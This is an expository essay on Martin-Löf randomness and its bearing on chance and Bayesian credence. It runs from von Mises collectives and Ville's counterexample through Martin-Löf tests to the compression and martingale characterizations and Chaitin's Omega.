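# Martin-Löf randomness, chance and Bayesian credence

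## Infinite sequences, chance and degrees of belief

Martin-Löf randomness is a mathematical criterion for calling a single infinite list of outcomes random. The list must pass every statistical test that an algorithm can specify. The Swedish logician and statistician Per Martin-Löf proposed the criterion in 1966. Philosophers now use it in arguments about what physical probability is and how strongly a rational person should expect one outcome rather than another.

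The criterion answers a puzzle about coins. If we toss a fair coin ten times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the results 0000000000 and 0110100011 have the same probability, 1 in 1,024. Yet most people would say that only the second looks random. Downey and Hirschfeldt (2019), in *Algorithmic Randomness*, begin with two longer sequences, one that alternates 1 and 0 and one that Downey got by tossing a coin, and remark that only a contrarian would deny that the second is more random. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, imagines a bet with a stranger whose supposedly fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. When we protest, the stranger replies that every string of a hundred tosses has the same tiny probability and that one of them had to come up. A side bet against a hundred heads would have protected us from that result, but not from 101010... or the binary digits of π.

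We can't tell whether a string is random from the size of a class it belongs to, because every string belongs to many classes, some huge and some tiny, including one that contains only that string. Of the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses, 252 contain five 0s and five 1s, and only one contains ten 0s. This puts 0110100011 in a large class and 0000000000 in a tiny one, but 0101010101 is in the same large class as 0110100011, and nobody would call it random. We also can't reliably pick out the classes that matter by looking at a string. Vitányi prints the string 01000110110000010100111001, which looks haphazard but lists 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on in order.

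### Sequences and measures

From here on, a string is a finite list of 0s and 1s, and a sequence is an infinite one, representing the outcomes of endless trials. Mathematicians call the set of all sequences Cantor space. In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot calls a set basic if it consists of all the sequences with a given finite beginning, such as 101. Belot counts as an event any set that can be built from basic sets by taking complements and unions at most countably many times, which means as many times as fit in a numbered list, possibly an endless one.

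A measure assigns a probability to every event. It gives the whole space probability 1, and it is countably additive: if no two events in a numbered list overlap, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. To define a measure, it is enough to give the probability that a sequence begins with each finite string, subject to two conditions. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of any string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-step continuations. For example, the probabilities of 1010 and 1011 must add up to the probability of 101. By a standard theorem, such an assignment extends to all events in exactly one way.

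The fair-coin measure gives every string of length n the probability 1/2^n, so the set of sequences beginning with 101 gets 1/8. A Bernoulli measure describes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. If the probability of a 0 on each toss is r, a string with k 0s and m 1s gets r^k × (1 − r)^m. Belot suggests thinking of a measure as a set of instructions that Nature, who owns a coin of every possible bias, follows to choose the next coin to toss given the history so far. Under a Bernoulli measure, Nature tosses the same coin every time. A Dirac measure gives probability 1 to a single sequence, so Nature uses only coins that are certain to land the required way.

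Biased coins make the puzzle look worse. Take r = 1/3, so that 1s are twice as probable as 0s. The string 0110100011 then has a probability of about 1 in 1,845, and ten 1s in a row are 32 times as probable. The most probable string of that length is therefore also the most monotonous. So a string's probability doesn't indicate how random it looks. The same is true for a fair coin, though less strikingly, because all strings of the same length are equally probable.

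### Probability zero

Every finite sequence of fair-coin tosses has a positive probability, however small, but every infinite sequence has probability zero, whether it is all 0s or highly disorderly. Any infinite sequence belongs to the set of sequences that share its first toss, which has probability 1/2, to the set that share its first two tosses, which has probability 1/4, and so on. The probability of the sequence itself must be below all of these, so it can only be zero.

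An event with probability zero can still happen. If someone could toss a fair coin forever, some sequence would come up, and whichever it was would have had probability zero. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility* (2019) describes the all-0 sequence as an outcome that can happen but is not random. This is consistent with the probabilities summing to 1, because countable additivity covers only events that fit in a numbered list, and there are too many sequences for any such list. Even a set with as many members as the set of all sequences can have probability zero. One example is the set of sequences in which the second toss matches the first, the fourth matches the third, and so on forever. The set is that large because each pair leaves one free choice, but the probability that the first n pairs all match is 1/2^n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

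A definition of randomness can't rule out every sequence that lies in a set of probability zero, because every sequence lies in such a set, the one containing only itself. Only some probability-zero sets can count against a sequence, and Martin-Löf proposed using algorithms to specify which ones.

### What "computable" means

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer program could carry out, given unlimited time and memory (logicians make this exact with an idealised computer, the Turing machine). Belot gives the three definitions that matter here:

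- A sequence is computable if a single program, given any number n, returns its first n terms.
- A real number is computable if a single program, given any n, returns a fraction within 1/n of it.
- A measure is computable if a single program, given any n and any string, returns a fraction within 1/n of the probability of that string.

All fractions, π and the square root of 2 are computable numbers. A Bernoulli measure is computable exactly when its bias is computable, and a Dirac measure is computable exactly when the sequence to which it assigns probability 1 is computable.

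Most sequences are not computable. A program is a finite piece of text, so there are only countably many programs, and hence only countably many computable sequences. Each has fair-coin probability zero, and by countable additivity so does the set of all of them. A fair coin therefore has probability 1 of producing a sequence that no program can print, even though the fair-coin measure itself is about as easy to compute as a measure can be. Several later arguments depend on the distinction between computable probabilities and computable outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

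### Chance, randomness and credence

In ordinary English, "random" and "by chance" are nearly interchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* uses the name "Commonplace Thesis" for the corresponding claim that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. The thesis is substantive only if the two terms have different meanings.

Chance is physical probability. The philosopher David Lewis held that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it and whether or not any similar atom exists. Chance belongs to the process, not the result. A coin that is tossed only once and lands tails still had a chance of 1/2 of landing heads. Since heads never occurred, the coin and the way it was tossed must explain that chance. The same result can also come about without chance, as when someone places a coin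 heads up. Chances also change with time. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis describes a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% after half an hour of bad turns, 78% at 11:45, and 100% from the moment of arrival.

Martin-Löf's criterion treats randomness as a property of outcomes. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle distinguishes random processes from random products, and the criterion applies to products. A fair coin has the same chance of producing a hundred heads in a row as it has of producing any particular mixed sequence of a hundred tosses, so if only one of these sequences is random, the difference must lie in the outcomes. Eagle also describes someone who keeps rolling two dice and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The process is pure chance,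 but the record is nearly all 0s, and Eagle counts it as a non-random product. The mathematical usage is more discriminating, because a sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a measure. A typical record of the dice rolls fails badly under the fair-coin measure but can still pass every test for the Bernoulli measure that gives 1 a probability of 1/36.

Credence is degree of belief, or how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1. As Eagle points out, a person can be certain of an outcome in a random sequence, while being unsure of one in a sequence that isn't random. Someone who watched a coin land is certain of the result, however disorderly the record it belongs to. The binary digits of π can be computed by a short program, but a person who has never calculated the trillionth digit may reasonably be 50% confident that it is a 1.

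People conflate randomness, chance and credence partly because the same measure can be used for all three. Zaffora Blando notes in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that a measure may represent a person's initial opinions or the true chances that govern a process. It is also the standard by which a sequence counts as random or not.

### The Bayesian framework

Bayesians hold that credences should obey the rules of probability and that agents should update them by conditioning on the evidence. Here the prior, which represents the agent's credences before seeing any outcome, is a probability measure on the space of sequences. The evidence at each stage is a finite initial segment of a single sequence, and it grows as the agent sees more outcomes.

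A Bayesian agent updates credences by conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as two steps, in which the agent sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For sequences, after the agent sees a string, the new credence in an event is the old credence that the string and the event would both occur, divided by the old credence in the string.

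Suppose an agent gives 1/4 of the weight to the fair-coin measure and 3/4 to the Bernoulli measure on which a 0 has probability 1/3, a prior that Zaffora Blando's paper uses for another purpose. The agent's credence that the first toss will be 0 is (1/4 × 1/2) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 3/8. If it is 0, the weight on the fair coin rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because a fair coin made that result more probable, and the credence that the next toss will also be 0 rises to 7/18. An agent whose prior was the fair-coin measure alone would learn nothing from the tosses, and after a thousand 0s in a row would still give the next 0 a credence of 1/2, even though both agents conditionalize correctly. Bayesians disagree over whether anything beyond coherence makes one prior better than another. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible, while objective Bayesians add further norms, for example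 that credence should be spread evenly unless there is a reason against it.

Priors are also assumed throughout to be countably additive and to give every string positive credence. Belot justifies the second assumption by arguing that a rational agent should not be certain in advance that any particular finite body of data will never turn up. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) make the same assumption in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. In practice, it also means that conditionalization never requires dividing by zero.

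Lewis went further, holding that a reasonable agent gives zero credence only to a proposition true in no possible world, because conditionalizing can never raise a credence that starts at zero. Applied to sequences, this would require a positive credence in each one, which ordinary numbers do not allow. At most ten sequences can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all the sequences with positive credence fit on a numbered list, but the full set of sequences does not. Lewis accepted the consequence and allowed infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The framework here keeps to ordinary numbers. A prior can therefore be positive on all strings, since they fit on a numbered list, and on some sequences, but never on all sequences.

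### How credence should follow chance

Chance and credence are distinct, but surely a person who knows the chances should pay attention to them. Lewis's Principal Principle makes this exact. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

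On the supposition that the chance of A is x, one's credence in A should also be x, unless one has inadmissible evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* compares chance here to an expert to whom a rational person defers.

Lewis explains the principle with a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. Suppose you then learn that the same coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but you remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Your credence should stay at 50%, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance, and you are already sure what the chance is. Evidence of this kind is admissible. In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, even though the chance just before noon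 was still 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it is evidence about the outcome itself, not just about the chance.

Usually you are unsure of the chance. Lewis supposes that you are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 62%, the average of the three chances weighted by your confidence in each. The agent who gave the first 0 a credence of 3/8 averaged in the same way.

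Lewis's agent has credences about chances, but a prior on the space of sequences covers only outcomes, and "the chance of heads is 50%" does not seem to be a claim about which outcomes occur. To apply the principle, one must either add chance hypotheses to the space or identify each of them with a set of sequences. A reductionist theory of chance, on which the pattern of actual outcomes fixes the chances, takes the second approach. Martin-Löf randomness then looks like a natural way to choose the sets. The hypothesis that the coin is fair would be true at exactly those sequences that are random relative to the fair-coin measure.

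That proposal raises two questions. The first is whether the randomness of outcomes can ground chance, so that a sequence's passing every test for a fair coin makes it true that each toss had a chance of 1/2. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) points out that randomness guarantees the right frequencies in the limit, but that limiting frequencies do not by themselves entail a probability for any single trial. Any such account has to close this gap. The second question is whether Bayesian credences fit with the criterion. If an agent conditionalizes on the tosses one by one and has a prior that a computer could calculate, can the agent defer to every chance that such a theory recognises, and will the agent learn those chances when the outcomes are random?

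## How to test a single sequence for randomness

To answer either question, we have to say exactly which sequences count as random. Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician and philosopher, tried to do this before Martin-Löf. In 1919 he proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, which he called collectives, much as geometry studies lines and planes. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen explain in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that a collective of coin tosses had to meet two conditions. The frequency of heads must approach a limit as the tosses continue, and the limit must be the same in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule can pick out. A selection rule decides whether to include a toss using only its position and the results of earlier tosses.

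The sequence 101010... shows why the frequency condition is not enough. Its limiting frequency of 1s is 1/2, but selecting every second toss gives only 0s. Von Mises took the selection condition from the experience of gamblers. For example, the logician Alonzo Church writes in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* that nobody gains in the long run by betting only on every seventh toss, or only after four tails in a row. Von Mises then defined the probability of heads as its limiting frequency in a collective, so his definition of probability depends on a prior definition of randomness.

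### Which selection rules to allow

Von Mises never settled which rules were admissible. If we admit every rule that exists as a mathematical function, the only collectives left are those with a limiting frequency of 0 or 1, because for any sequence, some rule picks exactly the places where that sequence has a 1. The rule could be a list of positions (toss 2, toss 3, toss 7 and so on), which doesn't use the outcome of the toss being selected. Such a list exists even though nobody could write it down without already knowing the sequence.

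One response was to allow very few rules. Three authors, including the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, in effect proposed allowing only rules that pick the tosses following some fixed block, such as 011. But an algorithm can print sequences that pass this test. One of them continues the orderly list 0100011011000..., which Vitányi used as an example of a string that only looks haphazard. Von Mises objected that a sequence we can predict is not random.

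In Vienna in the mid-1930s, the statistician Abraham Wald found a better answer, which was to allow any countable set of selection rules. He argued that a logical system has only countably many formulas, so nobody working within one could state more rules than that. If we apply a selection rule to fair tosses, the tosses we keep are also fair, so the probability that the frequency of heads among them fails to approach 1/2 is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proofs of Selected Theorems* sets out why countably many sets of probability zero together still have probability zero. A sequence of fair tosses therefore meets the frequency requirement for every rule in the set, and so is a collective, with probability one.

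Church proposed in 1940 that the allowed rules should be the computable ones. A roulette player has to work out whether to bet, so they can't use a system they have no way to compute. On this definition, no computable sequence is a collective with a limiting frequency strictly between 0 and 1, because a program that prints the sequence also provides a rule that picks out its 1s.

### Ville's counterexample

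Jean Ville showed that this approach fails for every countable set of selection rules. For any such set, there is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence the rules pick out, yet no initial segment has more 1s than 0s (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein 2018, *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*).

The construction is easy to follow when there are finitely many rules. Suppose there are just two: pick every toss, and pick every toss that follows a 1. This sorts the tosses into two groups, those picked only by the first rule and those picked by both. Within each group, we alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. Only the first rule picks toss 1, so we write 0. Toss 2 follows a 0, so it is the second toss in the same group and we write 1. Toss 3 follows a 1, so it is the first toss picked by both rules and we write 0. Continuing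 in this way gives 01001100110011...

Within each group the tosses read 010101..., so each 1 is matched by an earlier 0, and the 1s never outnumber the 0s. Each group has at most one unmatched 0 at any time, and k rules give at most 2^k groups, so the 0s lead by at most 2^k in any subsequence that a rule selects. That lead becomes negligible as the tosses accumulate, and the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2. In the sequence above, every toss after two 0s in a row is a 1, so a third rule that selects those tosses would find only 1s. But we can add that rule to the list and build a new sequence in which the frequency approaches 1/2 under all three rules.

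With infinitely many rules, each group might come up only once, and the construction would produce only 0s. Lieb and colleagues avoid this by adding rules to the groups gradually. Among the tosses that a given rule picks out, stage k eventually covers at least 3^k tosses but at most 2^k groups. Stage 10, for example, would cover at least 59,049 tosses and at most 1,024 groups. The unmatched 0s therefore become an ever smaller share of the tosses. Wald had used a similar construction to show that collectives exist, and Bienvenu and colleagues point out that it has the same defect, with 0 and 1 exchanged.

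Picking the next toss whenever the 0s and 1s are level doesn't exclude every sequence in which the 1s never lead. Each toss this rule picks from such a sequence has to be a 0, since a 1 would put the 1s ahead. But if the rule is in the set, Ville's theorem gives a sequence in which the counts are level only finitely often. The rule then picks out a finite subsequence, and von Mises's condition applies only to infinite ones.

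In Ville's sequence, the number of 1s in the first n terms never exceeds n/2. A fair coin almost never behaves like this. The probability that 1s never take the lead is about 8% for 100 tosses and 0.8% for 10,000, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability one, the number of 1s in n fair tosses exceeds n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often, and falls short by as much infinitely often. At a million tosses this quantity is about 1,150. Ville recalled looking for sequences whose frequencies converged too fast in a 1955 account of the discovery, translated as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009).

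Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change the definition. Wald complained that critics who had attacked collectives for excluding some sequences were now attacking them for not excluding enough. A later study, *Roots of Randomness*, defends von Mises, arguing that Ville's objection depends on a view of probability that von Mises did not hold. If probability is just the limiting frequency in a collective, an event of probability zero can still occur, and a collective need not obey every law that holds with probability one.

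This defence keeps collectives consistent, and they may still serve to define probability as frequency. But it gives up the idea that a collective behaves as endless fair tosses should. It is also less convincing if we take von Mises's appeal to gamblers seriously, because a definition meant to exclude successful gambling systems should also exclude the one Ville described. He showed that someone who knows that the frequency will converge from one side, and who can vary the stakes, can win without limit.

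Wald also suggested a repair. We add rules that, with probability one, pick only finitely many tosses, and we reject any sequence from which such a rule picks infinitely many. Nobody seems to have pursued this idea at the time. Bienvenu and colleagues note that if we use the computable rules of this kind, we get exactly the sequences that Martin-Löf later called random.

### Martin-Löf's definition

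Martin-Löf, who did not yet know the work of Wald, Church and Ville, approached the problem differently. While studying in Moscow in 1964–65 with Andrei Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern axioms, he first tried to define random sequences as those whose beginnings no program can compress. He found that the simplest version of this definition excludes every sequence. He had taken from the French mathematician Émile Borel the idea that a random sequence should avoid sets of probability zero, and he realised that algorithms can specify only countably many such sets.

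Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, starts from ordinary statistical practice. To test whether a coin is fair at a significance level of 1/1024, a statistician chooses a set of results that a fair coin would produce with probability at most 1/1024, and rejects the hypothesis if the actual result is in the set. Martin-Löf uses the levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and requires a single program to specify the rejected results at all of them. For the fair-coin measure, the definition goes as follows:

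1. A program takes a number n and lists strings one after another, possibly forever.
2. The nth set of the test contains every sequence that begins with a string on the nth list. Its probability must be at most 1/2^n, and it must contain the set for n + 1.
3. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all of these sets. It passes if, for some n, none of its beginnings is on the nth list.
4. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

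Mathematicians call the sets in step 2 open, which here means that each is a union of basic sets. If a sequence belongs to an open set, some finite beginning of the sequence is enough to show this. The program only has to list the strings that count against a sequence, and doesn't have to identify the strings that will never appear on the list. Martin-Löf called this the weakest requirement imaginable, and noted that the tests statisticians use are much simpler.

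A sequence fails a test if it lies in every one of the test's sets. The nth set has probability at most 1/2^n, so the probability of failing is zero. The definition also requires the sets' probabilities to shrink at a known rate. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) explain in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* that allowing every computably listed series of open sets whose intersection has probability zero would exclude too many sequences from counting as random. The mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr later argued for a stricter condition, that the sets have exactly computable probabilities.

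### Why a program must list the sets

A program must be able to list the open sets in a test, because otherwise no sequence would be random. If we allowed any series of open sets with small enough probabilities, we could make a test for any given sequence by letting the nth set contain all sequences that start with the same n outcomes. Every sequence would then fail the test made for it. Terwijn (2015), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, likens Martin-Löf's restriction on tests to Church's solution, which was to admit only computable selection rules.

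Some sequences still fail the tests made for them alone. If a program can print a sequence, it can also list the first n outcomes for every n, so the test is legitimate. Therefore no computable sequence, including the binary digits of π, is random relative to the fair-coin measure. If a sequence isn't computable, no program can carry out its tailor-made test. Such a program would list, for each n, at least one string that begins with the first n outcomes, so we could use the program to compute the sequence. An uncomputable sequence may still fail some other test.

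This restriction might let through sequences that a good statistician would reject. Martin-Löf replied that any test we could ever use comes with an explicit prescription. To prove that a law holds with probability one, mathematicians cover its exceptions with open sets of smaller and smaller probability, and in practice their proofs show how to list the strings that define those sets. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that this is true of the usual laws, including the law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm. This is good evidence about the laws we know, but it can't guarantee an algorithm for every law we may later care about.

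### Three tests at work

A simple test puts a sequence in the nth set if its first n outcomes are all 0. For each n, the program lists only the string of n 0s, so the nth set has probability 1/2^n. The sequence 0000... fails because it is in every set. Any sequence that contains a 1 passes. For example, if the first 1 appears at toss one million, the sequence is not in the millionth set.

A second test uses only the even places. A sequence is in the nth set if outcomes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2n are all 0. The odd places are free, so the program lists 2^n strings of length 2n. Each has probability 1/2^(2n), and together they have probability 1/2^n. This test catches an example from Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, in which a 0 is inserted after every outcome of a random sequence. Half of the new sequence is still noise, and no program can compute the whole sequence, but it isn't random. If each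 inserted outcome instead copies the one before it, the frequency of 1s stays at 1/2 and the even places are no longer all 0. The sequence then fails a similar test that checks whether the two outcomes in each of the first n pairs are the same.

The third test concerns frequency. We want to catch sequences in which the frequency of 1s keeps straying from 1/2 by 0.1 or more. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, says that the probability of straying this far at one particular length k is at most

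2e^(−2k × 0.1²) = 2e^(−0.02k).

The probability of straying at some length from N on is at most the sum of these bounds for k = N, N + 1, N + 2 and so on. Each term is e^(−0.02) times the one before, so the sum is

2e^(−0.02N) / (1 − e^(−0.02)) ≈ 101 × e^(−0.02N).

When N = 578, this is about 0.000964, just below the limit of 1/1024 (about 0.000977). When N = 577, it is about 0.000983, just above the limit. So the tenth set can contain every sequence that strays by 0.1 or more at some length from 578 on. Each further halving of the probability adds about 35 tosses to the starting length. A program can work out the starting length for every n and then list the strings that stray this far, length by length.

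A sequence fails this test only if its frequency of 1s differs from 1/2 by more than 0.1 infinitely often. Suppose that 70% of the first 1,000 outcomes are 1s but the frequency later stays within 0.1 of 1/2. The sequence is in the early sets, but it passes the test because some later set contains only sequences that deviate by more than 0.1 after the point where this one stops doing so. We can write similar tests with 0.01, 0.001 and so on in place of 0.1. A Martin-Löf random sequence passes all of them, so its frequency of 1s approaches 1/2.

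We can also apply a computable selection rule first and run the frequency tests on the outcomes it picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* notes that the combined procedure is also a Martin-Löf test. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is therefore a collective in Church's sense.

The converse is false, because Ville's sequence fails a Martin-Löf test. The nth set in the test contains every sequence whose 1s never outnumber its 0s during the first k tosses, where k is large enough to make the probability of this at most 1/2^n. For a probability of 1/1024, k must be about 670,000. A program can compute k for every n and list the qualifying strings of length k, and Ville's sequence is in every set.

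### One test that covers all the others

A random sequence has to pass infinitely many tests. Martin-Löf proved that we can combine them into a single universal test, which a sequence passes if and only if it passes all of them.

The first step is to list all the tests. We can list all programs, but not every program stays within the limits on probability, and we can't always tell in advance which ones do. Martin-Löf solved this by running each program and checking its output as it appears. If the next string would push the probability of some set above its limit, we discard the string and end that program's list. A program that already describes a test keeps its full list. Any other program's list is cut short, possibly to nothing, but what remains is still a test. The result is a numbered list of all the tests.

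The nth set of the universal test is the union of set n + 1 from test 1, set n + 2 from test 2, set n + 3 from test 3, and so on. For n = 10, these sets have probabilities of at most 1/2048, 1/4096, 1/8192 and so on, so their union has probability at most 1/1024. In general, the nth set has probability at most 1/2^n, as a test requires. A sequence that fails test 7 lies in every set of test 7, including set n + 7 for every n. It therefore lies in every set of the universal test and fails that too.

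The non-random sequences are exactly those that fail the universal test, and they have probability zero, so the random sequences have probability one. This also follows more quickly from the fact that there are only countably many programs, as in Wald's argument for selection rules. The universal test also shows that a single program can describe, at every level, a cover for all the non-random sequences.

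Martin-Löf also used the universal test to grade sequences. The critical level of a sequence is the largest n for which it lies in the nth set, and a sequence is random if and only if its critical level is finite. A sequence's critical level may differ between universal tests, but if it is finite under one, it is finite under all of them.

### Other measures

The definition extends to any computable measure if we replace the fair-coin probability of each set with its probability under that measure. Martin-Löf also changed the bound, requiring the probabilities to be strictly below 1/2^n. The strict bound is needed because a program that computes two numbers to greater and greater accuracy will eventually detect that one is smaller, if it is, but may never detect that they are equal. With this change, the universal test works as before, and the random sequences have probability one under the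 chosen measure.

A sequence can be random for one bias but not another. Suppose a sequence is random relative to the fair-coin measure, and we test it against a coin that lands 1 with probability 2/3. Hoeffding's bound has the same form for every bias, so we can reuse the frequency test with the same starting lengths, replacing 1/2 with 2/3. The frequency of 1s in the sequence approaches 1/2, which is 1/6 away from 2/3, so it differs from 2/3 by more than 0.1 at every length from some point on, and the sequence fails the test. A similar argument shows that no sequence is random for two different computable biases.

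The all-0 sequence fails the simplest fair-coin test, but it is random relative to the Dirac measure that gives it probability 1. The probabilities of the sets in a test must shrink to 0, and any set that contains the sequence has probability 1 under that measure, so the sequence cannot belong to all of them. Martin-Löf randomness is therefore always relative to a given measure. Whether this makes the criterion circular as an account of chance is a separate, philosophical question.

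A sequence can still be random for several measures if at most one of them is a Bernoulli measure. For example, the earlier prior gives weight 1/4 to the fair coin and 3/4 to a coin that lands 0 with probability 1/3. The fair-coin probability of any event is at most four times its probability under this mixture. If we drop the first two sets of a test for the mixture, the remaining sets have mixture probabilities of at most 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their fair-coin probabilities are then at most 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so they form a test for the fair coin. A sequence that fails the mixture test also fails this fair-coin test, so every sequence that is random for the fair coin is random for the mixture.

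The restriction to computable measures leaves out some coins. Martin-Löf saw no reason to assume that the bias of a physical coin is a computable number. He therefore added a definition that doesn't mention the bias, with tests that compare each string only with others of the same length and the same number of 1s. At level n, a test may reject at most 1/2^n of the strings in each of these classes. Martin-Löf called the sequences that pass all these tests Bernoulli sequences, and showed that they have probability one under every Bernoulli measure, computable or not.

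Martin-Löf identified Bernoulli sequences with von Mises's collectives, but the two differ in two ways. Von Mises had to assume that the frequency of 1s has a limit, whereas Martin-Löf proved it from the irregularity of the sequence. Von Mises also explicitly allowed an event with limiting frequency zero to occur, whereas a Bernoulli sequence with limiting frequency zero contains no 1s. Of the 1,000 strings of 1,000 outcomes that contain a single 1, only one has it in first place. An early 1 in a sequence whose 1s later become vanishingly rare is therefore a striking regularity that a test can detect. *Roots of Randomness* treats this seemingly small disagreement as a sign that von Mises and Martin-Löf had irreconcilable intuitions about what should govern a definition of randomness.

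## Which definition of randomness to use

Martin-Löf defined randomness by tests, but two other ideas seem just as natural. A random sequence should have no short description, and nobody should be able to get rich by betting on it. The exact versions of both ideas pick out the same sequences as Martin-Löf's tests. But small changes to any of the three definitions give different classes of sequences, and people disagree about whether one class best fits the word "random".

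### Compression

A string of a million 0s has a short description, but most strings of that length have none much shorter than themselves. Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The program is itself a string, run on a fixed universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, reports that Kolmogorov first suggested calling a sequence random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, no program shorter than n − c prints its first n outcomes.

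Martin-Löf found that this version excludes every sequence, because a program's length gives the computer information beyond the program's digits. Suppose we number the strings in the order 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on, and a sequence begins with 0110, the 21st string. We use the next 21 outcomes as the program. The computer counts them, looks up the 21st string, and prints 0110 followed by the program. So 21 digits, plus a fixed number for the instructions, produce 25 outcomes. If we start with the first 10 outcomes instead of the first 4, we save 10 digits. We can make the saving as large as we like for any sequence.

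The solution is to allow only self-delimiting programs, where no program is the beginning of another. The digits then have to show where the program ends. This rule also limits how many short programs there can be. If we produce digits by tossing a fair coin, we get a given program of length k with probability 1/2^k, which we can call its weight. A sequence of tosses can't begin with two different programs, so the weights of all programs sum to at most 1.

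Defining randomness by program length works if the programs must be self-delimiting. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those for which some constant c limits how many digits we can save: for every n, the shortest self-delimiting program for the first n outcomes has at least n − c digits.

We can build a test that every compressible sequence fails. Let the nth set contain every sequence with a beginning that some program at least n digits shorter can print. The fair-coin probability of such a beginning is at most 1/2^n times the weight of its program. The weights sum to at most 1, so the set has probability at most 1/2^n. We can list these beginnings by running all programs in parallel and recording what they print. If, for every n, a sequence has a beginning that we can compress by at least n digits, then it lies in all of these sets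 and fails the test.

Suppose a sequence fails some test. The strings that define set 20 have a total probability of at most 1/2^20, once we remove overlaps. If we give each of them a program 10 digits shorter than itself, the programs have a total weight of at most 1/2^10. We do the same for every n, using set 2n and saving n digits. The total weight is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that self-delimiting programs of these lengths exist. The sequence has a beginning in every set, so no constant limits how many digits we can save on its beginnings.

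### Betting

Ville's answer to von Mises was a bettor who can vary the stakes. A martingale is a function d that gives the bettor's capital after each string. The capital can never be negative, and the bets must be fair. For the fair-coin measure, this means that

d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1)) / 2,

where σ is any string and σ0 and σ1 are its two continuations.

In the previous section's sequence, every even place is 0. A bettor starts with 1 unit, stakes nothing on the odd places, and stakes everything on 0 at the even ones. After each of the first six outcomes, the capital is 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8. It reaches 1,024 after 20 outcomes and exceeds a million billion after 100. A single 1 in an even place would permanently reduce the capital to 0. After 2n outcomes, the capital is 2^n, the reciprocal of the probability used in the earlier test for the event that the first n even places are all 0.

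In general, a bettor who starts with 1 unit has a probability of at most 1/2^n of ever having more than 2^n. If the probability were higher, a bettor who stopped on passing 2^n would make a profit on average, which fair bets don't allow. So we can turn a martingale into a test by putting a sequence in the nth set if the capital ever exceeds 2^n. A program can list the strings where this happens even if it can only approximate the capital from below, because a rising approximation eventually passes 2^n if the true value does.

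We can also turn a test into a martingale. For each n, one bettor's capital is the probability that the sequence will lie in the nth set, given the outcomes so far. This starts at no more than 1/2^n and reaches 1 when the sequence enters the set. Together the bettors start with at most 1 unit, and their combined capital grows without bound on any sequence that fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* credits Schnorr with the theorem: a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no martingale that we can computably approximate from below grows without bound on it. The capital is also a ratio between two probabilities of the same outcomes, which connects Levin's version of the criterion to Bayesian reasoning.

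### Omega, a random sequence with an exact definition

Gregory Chaitin found a random sequence that has an exact definition, so "patternless" can be a misleading word for random sequences, even though these results suggest it. Suppose we give a universal computer a self-delimiting program, choosing each binary digit by tossing a fair coin. Chaitin's number Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. It is the sum, over all programs that halt, of the probability of tossing each one. If the only programs that halted were 00 and 010, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. The binary digits of the real Omega form a Martin-Löf random sequence.

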